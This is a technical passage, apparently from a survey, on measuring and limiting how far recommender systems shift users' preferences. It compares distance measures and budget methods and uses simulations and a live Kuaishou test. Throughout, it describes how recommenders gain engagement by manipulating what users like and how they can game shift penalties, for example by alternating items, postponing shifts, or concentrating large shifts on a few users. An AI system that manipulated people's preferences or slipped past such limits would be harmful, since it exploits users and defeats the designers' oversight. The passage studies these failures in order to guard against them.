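| Item picked | Engagement under current preferences | Engagement under the reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
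| 270 degrees | 1.00 | −0.77 | 1.77 |
| 200 degrees | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 130 degrees | −0.77 | 1.00 | −1.77 |

Carroll and colleagues call this measure a metric, but it meets only one of the four conditions for a metric in the mathematical sense, that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. A metric must also never be negative, be zero only between identical things, and be the same in both directions. Here the item at 130 degrees gives a negative distance, the item at 200 degrees gives a distance of zero between very different preferences, and swapping the current and reference preferences reverses the sign.

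A recommender that shows the item at 270 degrees gets an engagement of 1 and, at a penalty weight of one third, loses 0.59, for a net score of 0.41. This is worthwhile only if nothing in the catalogue would score higher for a user left at 130 degrees.

The item at 200 degrees incurs no penalty, even though the user has moved 140 degrees. But the user's engagement with it is only 0.34, the same as without the shift, so the recommender has gained nothing from moving them. The penalty begins as soon as the recommender serves items closer to 270 degrees.

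Recommending an old favourite at 130 degrees turns the penalty into a bonus of 0.59. The bonus is too small to offset that step's engagement of −0.77, but it can cancel a penalty from another step. A recommender that alternates between items at 270 and 130 degrees has a total distance of zero, although the user is 140 degrees from the reference the whole time. However, alternating lowers engagement to an average of only 0.12 per step.

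The 2022 simulation produced some negative totals. Under the long-horizon policy trained with both penalties, the items users picked scored 5.28 by their current preferences and 6.21 by their initial ones, a distance of −0.93. Users' preferences had changed, but the items suited their initial preferences better.

Carroll and colleagues wanted the distance to be small when the chosen items would also have appealed to the user under the reference preferences. The engagement difference meets this requirement. It equals the extra engagement that the shift produces on those items, which is what the recommender would gain from the shift. It is also in the same unit as the reward, so the penalized objective reduces to a weighted sum.

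However, the measure ignores any preference change that the chosen items do not reflect. If someone loses interest in local news while a recommender shows them only cooking videos, the distance can stay at zero. A user's preferences may also shift during a step in which they choose nothing, and that step would add nothing to the engagement difference. In the simulations in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, for example, users who click less are still exposed to neighbours whose opinions the recommendations have changed. Carroll and colleagues note that other distances could easily replace theirs.

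### Distances between two preference vectors

Cosine distance leaves the item out. For two preference vectors of length one, it is

1 − u · v

or one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 for identical directions, 1 for a right angle and 2 for opposite directions. The shift from 130 to 270 degrees scores 1.77 whatever the user picks. This equals the engagement difference for an item that matches the user's current preferences perfectly, so the two measures agree when the recommender always finds such an item.

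Cosine distance is never negative and is the same in both directions, but it is not a metric either, because two successive turns of 60 degrees score 0.5 each while a single turn of 120 degrees scores 1.5. It also gives small shifts disproportionately low scores, with a turn of 10 degrees scoring 0.015 and one of 90 degrees scoring 1. A designer who wants the penalty to grow in proportion to the shift can use the angle itself.

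Cosine distance also ignores how strong preferences are. If a user's values fall from 0.8 for cooking and 0.6 for football to 0.4 and 0.3, the vector's direction is unchanged and the cosine distance is zero, although the user now cares half as much about both. The straight-line (Euclidean) distance is 0.5. *Constructive Alignment* suggests Euclidean distance, or the sum of the absolute differences, for preferences represented as vectors.

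*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) shows that engagement can rise while a user's preferences move away from where they started. In its model, users' preferences turn toward items they like and away from items they dislike. Dean and Morgenstern score a recommender either by the user's affinity for the item shown or by the inner product of the user's current and initial preferences, which is one minus the cosine distance. If the recommender keeps showing a single item 80 degrees from the user's initial preferences, the preferences converge on that item. Affinity then rises toward 1 while the inner product falls toward 0.17.

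In the same model, an item at a right angle to the user's preference vector does not move that vector. A recommender that showed only such items would keep the cosine distance at zero, but engagement would also be zero. The engagement term in the objective therefore has to provide all of the incentive to show people things they like.

### Distances between distributions

The remaining measures compare probability distributions. A distribution can describe how one user divides their attention among kinds of content, or how tastes vary across a population. It can also describe a belief about one user's preferences, meaning the probability a model assigns to each possibility.

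The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln(P(i) / Q(i))

where P(i) and Q(i) are the probabilities of category i. Suppose a user divides their attention evenly between cooking and football, and later gives 90 percent to cooking. The KL divergence of the new division from the old is 0.37, but that of the old from the new is 0.51. The designer therefore has to choose a direction. If P gives any probability to a category that has none under Q, the divergence is infinite.

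KL divergence is common in calibrated recommendation, which tries to match the mix of content in a list to a target, such as the mix in the user's history. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of this field, gives three reasons for the choice: KL divergence is zero when the distributions match, responds to small differences, and favours less extreme distributions.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities:

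TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

Total variation distance ranges from 0 to 1 and is a true metric. In the cooking example it is 0.4, because 40 percent of the user's attention has moved.

Wasserstein distance also counts how far the probability moves, so it needs a distance between categories. Its simplest version, W₁, is the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. If cooking and football are 90 degrees apart, moving 40 percent of a user's attention from one to the other gives a W₁ of 36 degrees. If that attention moved instead from cooking to baking, 10 degrees away, W₁ would be 4 degrees, while total variation would still be 0.4.

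The difference matters in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, where users start around 130 degrees and tend to move toward 80 or 270 degrees. The table compares these two shifts for narrow distributions that do not overlap, using the centres of the distributions for the engagement difference and cosine distance.

| Measure | Input | 130 to 80 degrees | 130 to 270 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
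| Engagement difference, if the item matches current preferences | Two preference vectors and the chosen item | 0.36 | 1.77 |
| Cosine distance | Two preference vectors | 0.36 | 1.77 |
| KL divergence | Two distributions | Infinite | Infinite |
| Total variation | Two distributions | 1 | 1 |
| Wasserstein distance (W₁) | Two distributions and a distance between tastes | About 50 degrees | About 140 degrees |

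With total variation, once the preference distribution no longer overlaps the reference, moving it further adds no penalty. The recommender would then shift preferences to 270 degrees rather than 80, because simulated users near 270 degrees choose more predictably and so yield more engagement. Bringing preferences part of the way back, but not far enough to overlap the reference, would not reduce the penalty either.

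A designer can make the KL divergence finite by mixing a little of the new distribution into the reference. The two shifts still score the same, and the size of the penalty depends on the share the designer picks. Both shifts score 4.6 with a share of 1 percent and 6.9 with a share of 0.1 percent.

These problems shrink when distributions overlap. The simulated users' initial preferences have a standard deviation of 20 degrees. The total variation distance between two normal curves of that width is 0.79 when their centres are at 130 and 80 degrees, and almost exactly 1 when they are at 130 and 270.

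KL divergence can also reflect how far apart preferences are, provided neither distribution reaches zero. Carroll and colleagues represent beliefs about preferences with combinations of von Mises distributions, which resemble bell curves wrapped around a circle. For two single curves of equal width, the KL divergence is the cosine distance between their centres multiplied by a factor that is larger for narrower curves. The same shift therefore gives a larger divergence when the model's estimate is less uncertain.

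In practice, the choice of measure can change whether two distributions count as close. *From Content Sharing to Opinion Shaping* (Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) models opinions spreading with posts through a network of 100 people, and compares the final distribution of opinions with two approximations that need less computation. On a scale from 0 to 1, W₁ stayed below 0.05 in every case. Total variation was sometimes much higher, and so was Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that is always finite. The approximations put opinions in roughly the right places but sometimes got the shape of the distribution wrong.

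W₁, however, treats a large shift in a few people like a small shift in everyone. If 2 percent of users move 140 degrees and the rest stay put, W₁ is 2.8 degrees, the same as if every user had moved 2.8 degrees. Another version, W₂, averages the squared distances and then takes the square root, which gives about 20 degrees in the first case and 2.8 degrees in the second. W₂ is therefore the better choice for a designer who worries most about drastic change in a minority of users.

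### Shift in each user and shift in the population

Suppose half of a platform's users have preferences at 130 degrees and half at 270, and a recommender leads the two groups to swap preferences. Every user has moved 140 degrees, but each point still has half the users, so any distance between the population's preference distributions before and after the swap is zero.

Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, show how a recommender could bring about something similar. In their model, a user's next opinion is a weighted average of their initial opinion, their current opinion and the latest recommendation. In one example, each user gets a random first recommendation, which the system then repeats forever. The user's opinion settles somewhere between where it started and the recommendation. If initial opinions and recommendations both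 follow the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, their formulas give these results:

| Weight of the recommendation in the final opinion | Population shift (W₂) | Typical individual shift (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

When the recommender's influence has a weight of 1, every user ends up with the opinion of a randomly drawn recommendation. This reshuffles opinions among users without changing how many people hold each one. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 doubles the individual shift and removes the population shift.

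Lanzetti and colleagues also simulated recommenders that try a new random recommendation at regular intervals and keep whichever has earned the most. When users had little attachment to their initial opinions, the settings with the largest individual shifts tended to have the smallest population shifts, but this pattern weakened as attachment grew.

The Wasserstein distance between a population's old and new opinions is never larger than the corresponding average individual shift. Matching each user's old opinion with their new one is one way to turn the old distribution into the new one, and the Wasserstein distance is based on the way that requires the least movement. Anonymous surveys before and after a new recommender can therefore show that it changed people's opinions. If the survey results stay the same, individual users may still have changed their opinions, and a platform has to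 follow the same users over time to rule that out.

A population's overall preferences can also shift when its mix of users changes, even if no individual's preferences do. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) simulates a news recommender that affects both what each type of user likes and how often that type returns. It measures changes in interests by the cosine distance for each type, and changes in the user base by KL divergence. After a few hundred steps, the user base had usually collapsed to a single type. Departures alone could cause this collapse, so penalizing shifts in the population's distribution might punish a recommender for losing users whose tastes it never altered.

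### Recent measures of drift

Later work has mostly measured drift in behaviour. *MEMOIR* (2026) divides each user's Amazon reviews into time windows and computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the category distributions of adjacent windows. It combines this with the variation in the user's average rating and the share of items that are new to them.

The combined score can identify users whose behaviour changes more than other people's, which is its purpose there. As a shift penalty, it would not separate change caused by a recommender from change that would have happened anyway. It also counts the top quarter of users as high-drift, however much everyone has changed. Because Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores how similar categories are, a complete switch from thrillers to crime novels scores the same as one from thrillers to gardening books.

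*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) measures how similarly users behave. For three of the recommenders it tested on Amazon data, average similarity more than doubled between no adoption and full adoption. On data from the music service Last.fm, the largest increase was about 15 percent. This measure detects convergence but would not detect a shift that moved everyone by the same amount in the same direction.

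A distance measures the size of a preference shift but not its direction. For a user who starts at 130 degrees, a shift to 80 and a shift to 180 have the same cosine distance, even if the catalogue makes only one of them profitable. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026) separates size from direction in a related problem, the change in recommendation lists when the system receives a cue about the user's identity. One score measures how much the list changes, and another measures whether it moves toward items that are unusually popular with that identity group. These scores describe the system's output rather than users' tastes, but a platform could check preference shift in a similar way by testing whether users tend to move toward the content it has most of.

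### When preferences are uncertain

Nobody observes preferences directly, so the designer has only a belief about them. *Constructive Alignment* compares the user's expected preferences under the policy with those under the reference. Another option is to measure the distance between the designer's beliefs under the policy and under the reference, but that distance can be large just because one belief is less certain than the other.

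Suppose the reference belief is spread evenly between 125 and 135 degrees. The model was trained on little data about how people respond to a new policy, so its belief about the same user under that policy is spread evenly between 80 and 180 degrees. Both beliefs are centred on 130 degrees, so the expected direction is the same. Yet the total variation between them is 0.9, and W₁ is 22.5 degrees. The KL divergence is either 2.3 or infinite, depending on the order in which the beliefs are compared.

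A penalty on the distance between beliefs would discourage the recommender from showing slates whose effects the model cannot predict, even when those slates are harmless. Some designers may want that caution, but they could add it as a separate term with its own weight, so that the penalty does not treat the model's uncertainty as influence on the user.

Carroll and colleagues point out that different beliefs about preferences may imply exactly the same choices, in which case no amount of click data could tell them apart. When preferences are hidden, *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing the choices they would produce in a fixed situation. By that measure, beliefs that predict the same choices in that situation are at a distance of zero.

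However, comparing expected preferences can miss real shifts. Suppose a policy will move a user from 130 degrees to either 60 or 200, with equal probability. The average angle is still 130 degrees, so the distance is zero, although the user is certain to move 70 degrees. Similar cancellation occurs in a population average when two groups swap tastes.

The engagement difference is also sensitive to uncertainty, though less obviously. A belief affects an item's expected score only through the belief's average preference vector, which is shorter when the possible preferences point in different directions. The belief spread from 80 to 180 degrees has an average vector of length 0.88, while the narrow belief's is almost 1. An item at 130 degrees therefore scores 0.88 under the wide belief and 1.00 under the narrow one. If the reference belief is the wide one, the item's distance is 0.12 even though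 the expected direction is the same. The reference is more likely to be the uncertain side because a platform does not observe how the same user would have developed under it.

In the extreme case, the reference belief is spread evenly around the whole circle, and its average vector is zero. Every item then scores zero under the reference, so the distance equals the policy's entire engagement. The penalty therefore reduces every policy's score by the same proportion and no longer affects which policy does best.

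To avoid the cancellation, an evaluator can simulate the same user under the policy and under the reference, measure the angle between the two results, and average the angles over many such pairs. In the example with two possible outcomes, this gives the correct shift of 70 degrees. Both runs must use the same values for whatever the model does not know about the user, because two independent draws from the belief spread between 80 and 180 degrees differ by 33 degrees on average, even if the policy has no effect. Carroll and colleagues' procedure partly does this because it infers the user's initial preferences from their simulated history and predicts the reference from those. But it passes on a belief about the initial preferences rather than a single value, so the comparison still includes some of the uncertainty, along with any error in the belief.

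## Limiting how far preferences may move

Under a penalty, a recommender will still shift a user's preferences if the extra engagement outweighs the penalty. The designer can instead set a shift budget, which is the largest distance from the reference trajectory that a policy may produce. The recommender then learns to maximize engagement within that budget.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

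With R for total engagement, D for distance and B for the budget, the problem is

maximize R, subject to D ≤ B

R and D are averages over the randomness in what the recommender shows and what users pick. The standard framework for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process, in which each step produces a reward and a cost, and the policy must keep the expected total cost below a threshold. Here the reward is engagement and the cost is that step's distance from the reference.

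Training algorithms usually handle the limit by turning it into a penalty whose weight changes during training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Constrained Interactive Recommendation with Natural Language Feedback*, use this method for a shopping recommender that takes written comments. Their limit concerns how often the system breaks wishes the user has already stated, such as a request for ankle boots, and has nothing to do with preference shift, but the same procedure would work for a shift budget. The penalized score is

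R − λ(D − B)

where λ (lambda) is called the multiplier. Training repeats three steps:

1. Adjust the policy to raise R − λD. The term λB is the same for every policy, so it makes no difference here.
2. Estimate the distance D that the new policy produces.
3. Raise λ if D is above the budget and lower it if D is below, but never let it fall under zero.

At any given moment, then, the recommender is maximizing the same penalized objective as before, with λ as the penalty weight.

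In the ten-step example, leaving the user alone yields engagement of 5.0 with a distance of 0, and shifting the user yields 6.9 with a distance of 10.9. Suppose the budget is 4 and λ starts at 0. Training first produces the shifting policy, which is over budget, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.17, the recommender does better by leaving users alone, so the distance drops to zero and λ falls. The best solution is to shift about 37 percent of users and leave the rest alone, for an average distance of 4.0 and an average engagement of 5.7. Training may keep swinging around this solution, in which case the designer can average the policies from many rounds.

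### Setting a budget or setting a weight

No fixed penalty weight would reliably produce that mixture. Below 0.17 the recommender shifts everyone, above 0.17 it shifts no one, and at exactly 0.17 every mixture scores the same.

A budget also works better for longer interactions. A weight of 0.2 prevents the shift over ten steps but permits it over twenty. With a budget of 4, the share of users whom the recommender may shift falls from 37 percent over ten steps to about 15 percent over twenty, because each shift then totals a distance of 26.5. A designer who does not want the limit to tighten with longer interactions can set the budget per step.

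To set a weight, the designer has to decide how much engagement would justify a unit of shift, and learns only after training how much shift that allows. With a budget, the designer chooses the acceptable amount of shift first and learns afterwards how much engagement is lost. The final value of λ is the marginal gain in average engagement per unit of extra budget, about 0.17 in the ten-step example.

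A budget has no effect on shifts that stay within it. The milder shift considered earlier produced the same engagement of 6.9 with a distance of 3.9. A penalty weight of 0.5 would prevent this shift, but under a budget of 4 the multiplier stays at zero and the recommender shifts every user.

Choosing the budget may be no easier than choosing a weight. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022) tested constrained training at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. They ran a version of the multiplier method for comparison, but kept the multiplier fixed because they found it hard to decide what the limits should be.

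The engagement difference that Carroll and colleagues use has two problems as a budget. Its negative values can cancel positive ones, and a multiplier above 1 would reward the recommender for showing people things they currently dislike. Zhang and colleagues cap their multiplier, and a cap below 1 would prevent the second problem, but a capped multiplier may be too weak to enforce the budget. The angle between current and reference preferences avoids both problems.

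### Whose shift the budget limits

An average budget of 4 let the recommender shift more than a third of users by the full amount. Other ways of applying a limit would rule that out. Suppose the limit is 10 degrees from the reference, and compare three policies over ten steps:

- Under policy A, every user is 8 degrees away at every step.
- Under policy B, 5 percent of users are 100 degrees away at every step, and everyone else is at the reference.
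- Under policy C, every user is 40 degrees away for two steps and at the reference for the other eight.

| Limit | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all users and steps is at most 10 degrees | Passes (8) | Passes (5) | Passes (8) |
| Each user's average over the steps is at most 10 degrees | Passes (8) | Fails (100) | Passes (8) |
| Every user is within 10 degrees at every step | Passes (8) | Fails (100) | Fails (40) |
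| At most 5 percent of users are ever more than 10 degrees away | Passes (0%) | Passes (5%) | Fails (100%) |

By the overall average, policy B is the best of the three, although it is the only one that moves anybody by 100 degrees.

A per-user limit has to apply to how far each user's preferences actually move. If it applies only to the expected distance, the recommender can shift 37 percent of users, chosen at random, because everyone's expected distance before the selection is 4. To limit actual movement, the designer can keep a running total of the distance each user has moved and block any slate that would probably take them over the limit. The total is only as accurate as the estimates of the user's preferences.

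The limit in the last row of the table is a chance constraint, which caps the probability that a user leaves the safe set. It fits the standard framework if the designer assigns a cost of 1 to the step where a user first leaves the safe set and 0 to every other step, because the expected total cost then equals the probability of leaving. But moving a user further adds no cost once they have left. The recommender therefore gains most by using its 5 percent allowance on the users whose shift increases its reward most, and by moving them until further movement no longer increases that reward.

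### Distances that add up over steps

The multiplier method requires the constrained quantity to be a sum over steps, where each step's term may depend on the user's current state and the recommendation. An algorithm can then learn from individual users' records how much each recommendation contributes to the total. The angle between current and reference preferences can serve as the term for each step if the state includes both.

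A distance between two population distributions generally can't be split into separate amounts for each user. Suppose half of all users have preferences at 130 degrees and half at 270, and a recommender moves one user from 130 to 270. This takes the population further from its original distribution if nobody else has moved, but restores that distribution if another user has just moved from 270 to 130. The recommendation's effect on the distance depends on how other users have moved, so it can't be calculated from one user's record alone.

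Total variation is a partial exception. It is at most 0.1 exactly when no group of categories gains or loses more than 10 percentage points of the population's attention. With three categories, checking each one separately is enough. A category's share is an average over users, so each of these limits applies to a sum of per-user terms, and the designer can give each limit its own multiplier. But the number of groups to check roughly doubles with each added category, reaching 511 with ten.

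### Requiring no influence at all

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* analyses a constrained objective that in effect allows no preference shift caused by the system. The system maximizes reward as judged by the person's current preferences, but the person's preferences must follow the same probability distribution over time as they would if the system did nothing. The paper reasons that current preferences are a plausible standard once the system cannot gain by changing them.

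The comparison covers whole trajectories, so it would detect two groups swapping tastes, which a comparison of the population before and after would miss. It can still miss some influence. If a user is equally likely to take up cooking or football by chance, a system could determine which one without being detected, as long as it produced each outcome half of the time.

In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under the objective. In one example, the system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the theories even once changes his preferences at the next step, so any policy that does so before the final step breaks the constraint. The same rule would stop an AI trainer from encouraging someone to exercise. The paper concludes that the objective may be too conservative to be practical, and that using it means giving up on helping people improve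 their preferences beyond how they would have developed anyway.

When the limit is relaxed slightly, the best policy can be to influence a few users fully and leave the rest alone, rather than to influence everyone slightly. Over ten steps, always showing Bob conspiracy theories earns a reward of 800 and makes him a conspiracy theorist for nine steps, while doing nothing earns 100. If the limit allows an average of 0.9 steps as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to convert Bob completely with a probability of 10 percent and otherwise leave him alone, for an average reward of 170. Converting him for only the last few steps earns less for each step he spends as a conspiracy theorist, because the system loses 100 on the first showing and has less time to make up for it.

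### Holding preferences in place with a mix of items

A system that does nothing cannot recommend anything, so a useful recommender would have to make recommendations whose effects cancel out. Dean and Morgenstern work out when this is possible. In their model, preferences u and items x are vectors of length one, and after the recommender shows an item, the user's new preferences are

u + η(u · x)x

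rescaled to length one. The step size η (eta) sets how strongly users respond. The inner product u · x is the user's affinity for the item, and its sign determines whether the user moves toward the item or away from it.

If the recommender keeps showing the same item, each step multiplies the part of the user's preferences that points along the item by 1 + η and leaves the rest alone. The tangent of the angle between user and item therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 + η each time. (The paper's first proposition implies a slower rate for a constant step size, but its proof gives this one.) With η = 0.1 and an item 30 degrees from the user's initial preferences, the figures are:

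| Times shown | Angle between user and item | Affinity | Shift from initial preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 degrees | 0.866 | 0 |
| 1 | 27.7 degrees | 0.885 | 2.3 degrees |
| 10 | 12.5 degrees | 0.976 | 17.5 degrees |
| 20 | 4.9 degrees | 0.996 | 25.1 degrees |

Always recommending the item closest to the user's preferences does not prevent the drift. Unless the catalogue has an item that matches the initial preferences exactly, showing the closest item moves the user's preferences toward it. That item is then even closer, so the recommender keeps showing it. Dean and Morgenstern call the result "mode collapse" because everyone who starts near a given item ends up with the same preferences.

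They measure performance by regret, the total shortfall from a perfect score of 1 per step. When the score is affinity, repeatedly showing one item that the user likes at least slightly keeps regret below a fixed bound, about 1.9 in the example above, however long the interaction lasts. A recommender can therefore do well on affinity while learning very little about the user. When the score is the inner product of current and initial preferences, repeatedly showing any one item makes regret grow in proportion to the number of steps. In the example, regret per step approaches 0.134.

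A random mix of items can do much better. Suppose the user starts at 0 degrees and the catalogue has one item at 30 degrees and one at −30. If the recommender picks between them with equal probability, their pulls cancel on average, and the user's average affinity stays near 0.866. Showing just one of them would eventually raise affinity to nearly 1, but only by moving the user 30 degrees.

The items' pulls must cancel, and the mix must also bring the user back after a chance deviation. In this model, an item pulls hardest on a user who is 45 degrees away from it. If a user midway between items at 30 and −30 degrees leans toward one of them, that item's pull weakens and the other's strengthens, which returns the user to the middle. With items at 50 and −50 degrees, leaning toward one item strengthens its pull and weakens the other's, so the user moves further from the middle. Once the user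 has moved more than 40 degrees, they dislike the other item, and it pushes them further away.

The general condition uses the matrix

Σ = α₁x₁x₁ᵀ + α₂x₂x₂ᵀ + …

where αᵢ is the probability of showing item i and xᵢxᵢᵀ is the table of products of the item's coordinates. Before rescaling, the average effect of one recommendation is to turn u into u + ηΣu. The mix holds preferences in place if they point along the dominant eigenvector of Σ. An eigenvector is a direction that multiplication by Σ stretches or shrinks without turning, and the dominant one has the largest stretching factor, or eigenvalue. For the equal mix of two items, the eigenvectors lie at 0 and 90 degrees:

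| Items | Eigenvalue at 0 degrees | Eigenvalue at 90 degrees | Affinity at 0 degrees | Does the mix hold the user at 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±30 degrees | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.866 | Yes |
| ±45 degrees | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.707 | No, neither direction dominates |
| ±50 degrees | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.643 | No, the user drifts toward 90 or −90 |

With items at ±50 degrees, changing the probabilities would not help, because the pulls cancel at 0 only when the mix is equal. A richer catalogue might help. If it also had an item at 10 degrees, the recommender could hold the user at 0, with an average affinity of about 0.90, by showing that item 74 percent of the time and the one at −50 degrees 26 percent of the time. Dean and Morgenstern show that, in general, a suitable mix must consist largely of items well aligned with the preferences it is meant to hold. An efficient optimization procedure can find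 suitable probabilities or establish that none exist.

Their guarantee for random mixes has several conditions:

- Users become less responsive over time, with a step size of η / (t + s) at step t.
- The user starts within 45 degrees of the direction v that the mix holds.
- η is at least 8 divided by the gap between the two largest eigenvalues, and s is large enough for the chosen horizon and error probability.
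- No item in the mix has a negative inner product with another, with v or with the user's initial preferences.

With high probability, the regret over T steps is then at most

4e²(s + 2)(1 + ln((T + s) / s)) + T‖v − u₀‖

where e is about 2.718 and the last term is T times the straight-line distance between v and the initial preferences u₀. If the two are identical, that term vanishes and the bound grows only with the logarithm of T.

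The bound is more useful for showing how regret grows than as a practical guarantee. With s = 100, it drops below the largest possible regret only after roughly 19,000 recommendations, and the conditions may require a much larger s. The recommender must also know the initial preferences exactly, since any error in v adds to the bound at every step. Dean and Morgenstern show that someone who knows the model could in principle infer the initial preferences from exact ratings of sufficiently varied items, but they leave noisy ratings to future work.

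If users stay equally responsive, their preferences never settle. With items at ±30 degrees and η = 0.1, each recommendation moves the user by about 2 degrees, and chance runs of the same item add up. By a rough calculation, the user's typical distance from 0 in the long run is about 7 degrees, so the mix would satisfy a 10-degree limit on the average distance but would sometimes break a 10-degree limit that applied at every step. Strict alternation between the two items would keep the user within 2.4 degrees of 0. If the recommender could observe the user's current preferences and always show the item on the opposite side, even items at ±50 degrees would keep the user within 3 degrees.

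The model also shows why an average budget tends to produce a few large shifts. An unequal mix of items at ±30 degrees can hold the user at any angle between them. The table gives the long-run affinity for different budgets.

| Shift budget | Probability of showing the item at 30 degrees | Average affinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 0.50 | 0.866 |
| 10 degrees | 0.61 | 0.871 |
| 20 degrees | 0.74 | 0.897 |
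| 30 degrees | 1.00 | 1.000 |

Affinity rises very little over the first 10 degrees of shift and most over the last 10. If the budget is an average of 10 degrees per user, moving everyone by 10 degrees gives an affinity of 0.871, while moving a third of users by the full 30 degrees and leaving the rest in place gives 0.911. A recommender that maximizes engagement within an average budget would therefore concentrate the shift on a minority of users.

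### Predictive control of opinions

A recommender that measures users' opinions and corrects for drift is a feedback controller. Engineers have a well-developed method for controlling systems within limits, called model predictive control. The controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step, observes the result and plans again. Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024) apply this method to recommendation in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, but they aim to maximize engagement and set no limit on how far opinions may shift.

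In the paper's model, users hold opinions between 0 and 1. Each user's next opinion is a weighted average of their initial opinion, the opinions of people in their network and the opinion expressed in a recommendation that everyone receives. Engagement is higher when the recommendation is closer to users' opinions. The paper compares a predictive controller that plans 50 steps ahead with a simple one that always recommends the current average opinion.

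In 1,000 simulated networks of 20 users, the predictive controller always produced slightly more engagement than the simple one. In the networks with the fewest connections, it changed the average user's opinion by 0.5 percent compared with having no recommender, but the largest change was over 92.5 percent. The simple controller's largest change was 91.6 percent, so planning ahead was not the main cause. These percentages are relative to the opinion the user would otherwise have held, which exaggerates changes near zero, where a move from 0.02 to 0.0385 counts as 92.5 percent. Even so, a limit on the average change would not have revealed these cases.

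Planning made more difference in a network where one user held a fixed opinion of 0 and the other five started between 0.59 and 0.83. The five ignored this user's opinion, but the recommender had to show everyone the same content. Since it could not change the fixed opinion, it gained by moving the others toward 0. The predictive controller's final mismatch between recommendations and opinions was 57 percent lower than the simple controller's, and it shifted opinions by 24.9 percent more on average.

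The same method could enforce a shift budget by limiting each user's predicted opinion at each future step, which the multiplier method does not do directly. In this linear model, standard solvers could still find the best plan. But there may be no plan that satisfies every limit. If two easily influenced users hold opinions of 0.1 and 0.9, any single recommendation pulls at least one of them away from their current opinion. The planner also needs an accurate model of how opinions change, and Sprenger and colleagues say their controller assumes perfect knowledge that nobody could attain.

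A simpler result of theirs may be more useful in practice. For each user, they derive the lowest and highest opinions a recommender could eventually produce by always recommending 0 or always recommending 1. For example, if an isolated user starts at 0.6 and their next opinion is 50 percent initial opinion, 40 percent current opinion and 10 percent recommendation, the range is 0.50 to 0.67. If a user's whole range lies within the budget, the designer does not need to constrain long-run shift for that user.

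### Users who limit their own drift

Users can also limit how far their own preferences move by consuming less. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, a single user divides time into blocks, clicks on recommendations for the first part of each block and ignores them for the rest. While the user is not clicking, their opinion moves back toward its starting point. If the opinion is still too far from that point at the end of a block, the user clicks less in the next one.

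In the long run, this keeps the user within the tolerance at the end of each block, but not during the block. In one of their examples, opinions run from −1 to 1, the user starts at −1, the platform always recommends 1, and the tolerance is 0.1. A user who clicks on everything ends up at about 0.38. By their formulas, a user who limits drift settles on clicking twice in every block of eight steps. This user's opinion then rises to about 0.32 in each block and returns to within about 0.01 of −1 by the end. A platform that measured preference shift only monthly could miss a similar swing.

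*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* adds a social network and checks after every step whether the user's opinion has moved further from its starting point than the tolerance allows. Each time it has, the user divides their probability of clicking by a fixed number and never raises it again. If always clicking would take the user past the tolerance, this probability almost surely falls to zero, so they eventually stop consuming recommended content.

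Even a user who stops clicking may drift beyond the tolerance, because their friends go on clicking. Suppose everyone starts at −1, the platform recommends 1, and opinions follow the same formulas as in the previous example, except that the average opinion of the user's friends replaces the user's own current opinion. The friends settle at about 0.38. The user who has stopped clicking still ends up at about −0.39, a shift of 0.61, so ignoring recommendations would not keep them within a tolerance of 0.1. Ignoring them could still be worthwhile, since clicking on everything would have taken the user to 0.38. In the paper's utility function, the user weighs enjoyment of content against drift, and in this example they would prefer to stop clicking if enjoyment had less than about 43 percent of the weight.

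### Constrained training on a live platform

The live test by Cai and colleagues used limits on other goals. Kuaishou wanted to increase watch time without losing too many shares, downloads and comments. The team first trained a policy to maximize these interactions, then a second to maximize watch time while staying close to the first, as measured by KL divergence between the two policies' choices. After a few days of training on live traffic, they compared several systems for one day, each on 5 percent of users. The table shows the changes relative to Kuaishou's existing system.

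| System | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One combined reward | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Fixed multiplier with separate estimates for each goal | +0.283% | −1.075% | −0.519% | −0.773% |
| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Watch time, staying close to the interactions policy | +0.336% | +3.324% | +1.785% | −0.618% |

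The two-stage system increased watch time the most and also increased shares and downloads, and the company launched it across the platform. However, the limit was soft, since comments still fell. The differences in watch time are small for a one-day test, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

The test did not measure preference shift, but some of its findings probably apply to it. The fixed multiplier did poorly, which Cai and colleagues attribute to how rarely users share or comment. Every video produces a watch time, so that signal outweighed the others. Preference shift would be even harder to learn from, because users never report it and the platform would have to compute it from a user model.

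The team also estimated each goal separately so that each could have its own discount factor. They used 0.95 for watch time, which gives a reward 50 steps away about 8 percent of its full weight. If a designer discounted preference shift at the same rate, a recommender could stay within its budget by postponing the shift. A separate estimate would let the designer count late shifts in full.

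## Scoring recommendations by preferences the system did not shape

With a penalty or a shift budget, the designer has to measure how far preferences have moved and decide how much that matters. Farquhar and colleagues instead compute the reward as if the user's preferences had followed a baseline that the recommender cannot affect. Changing what users like therefore neither raises nor lowers the recommender's reward.

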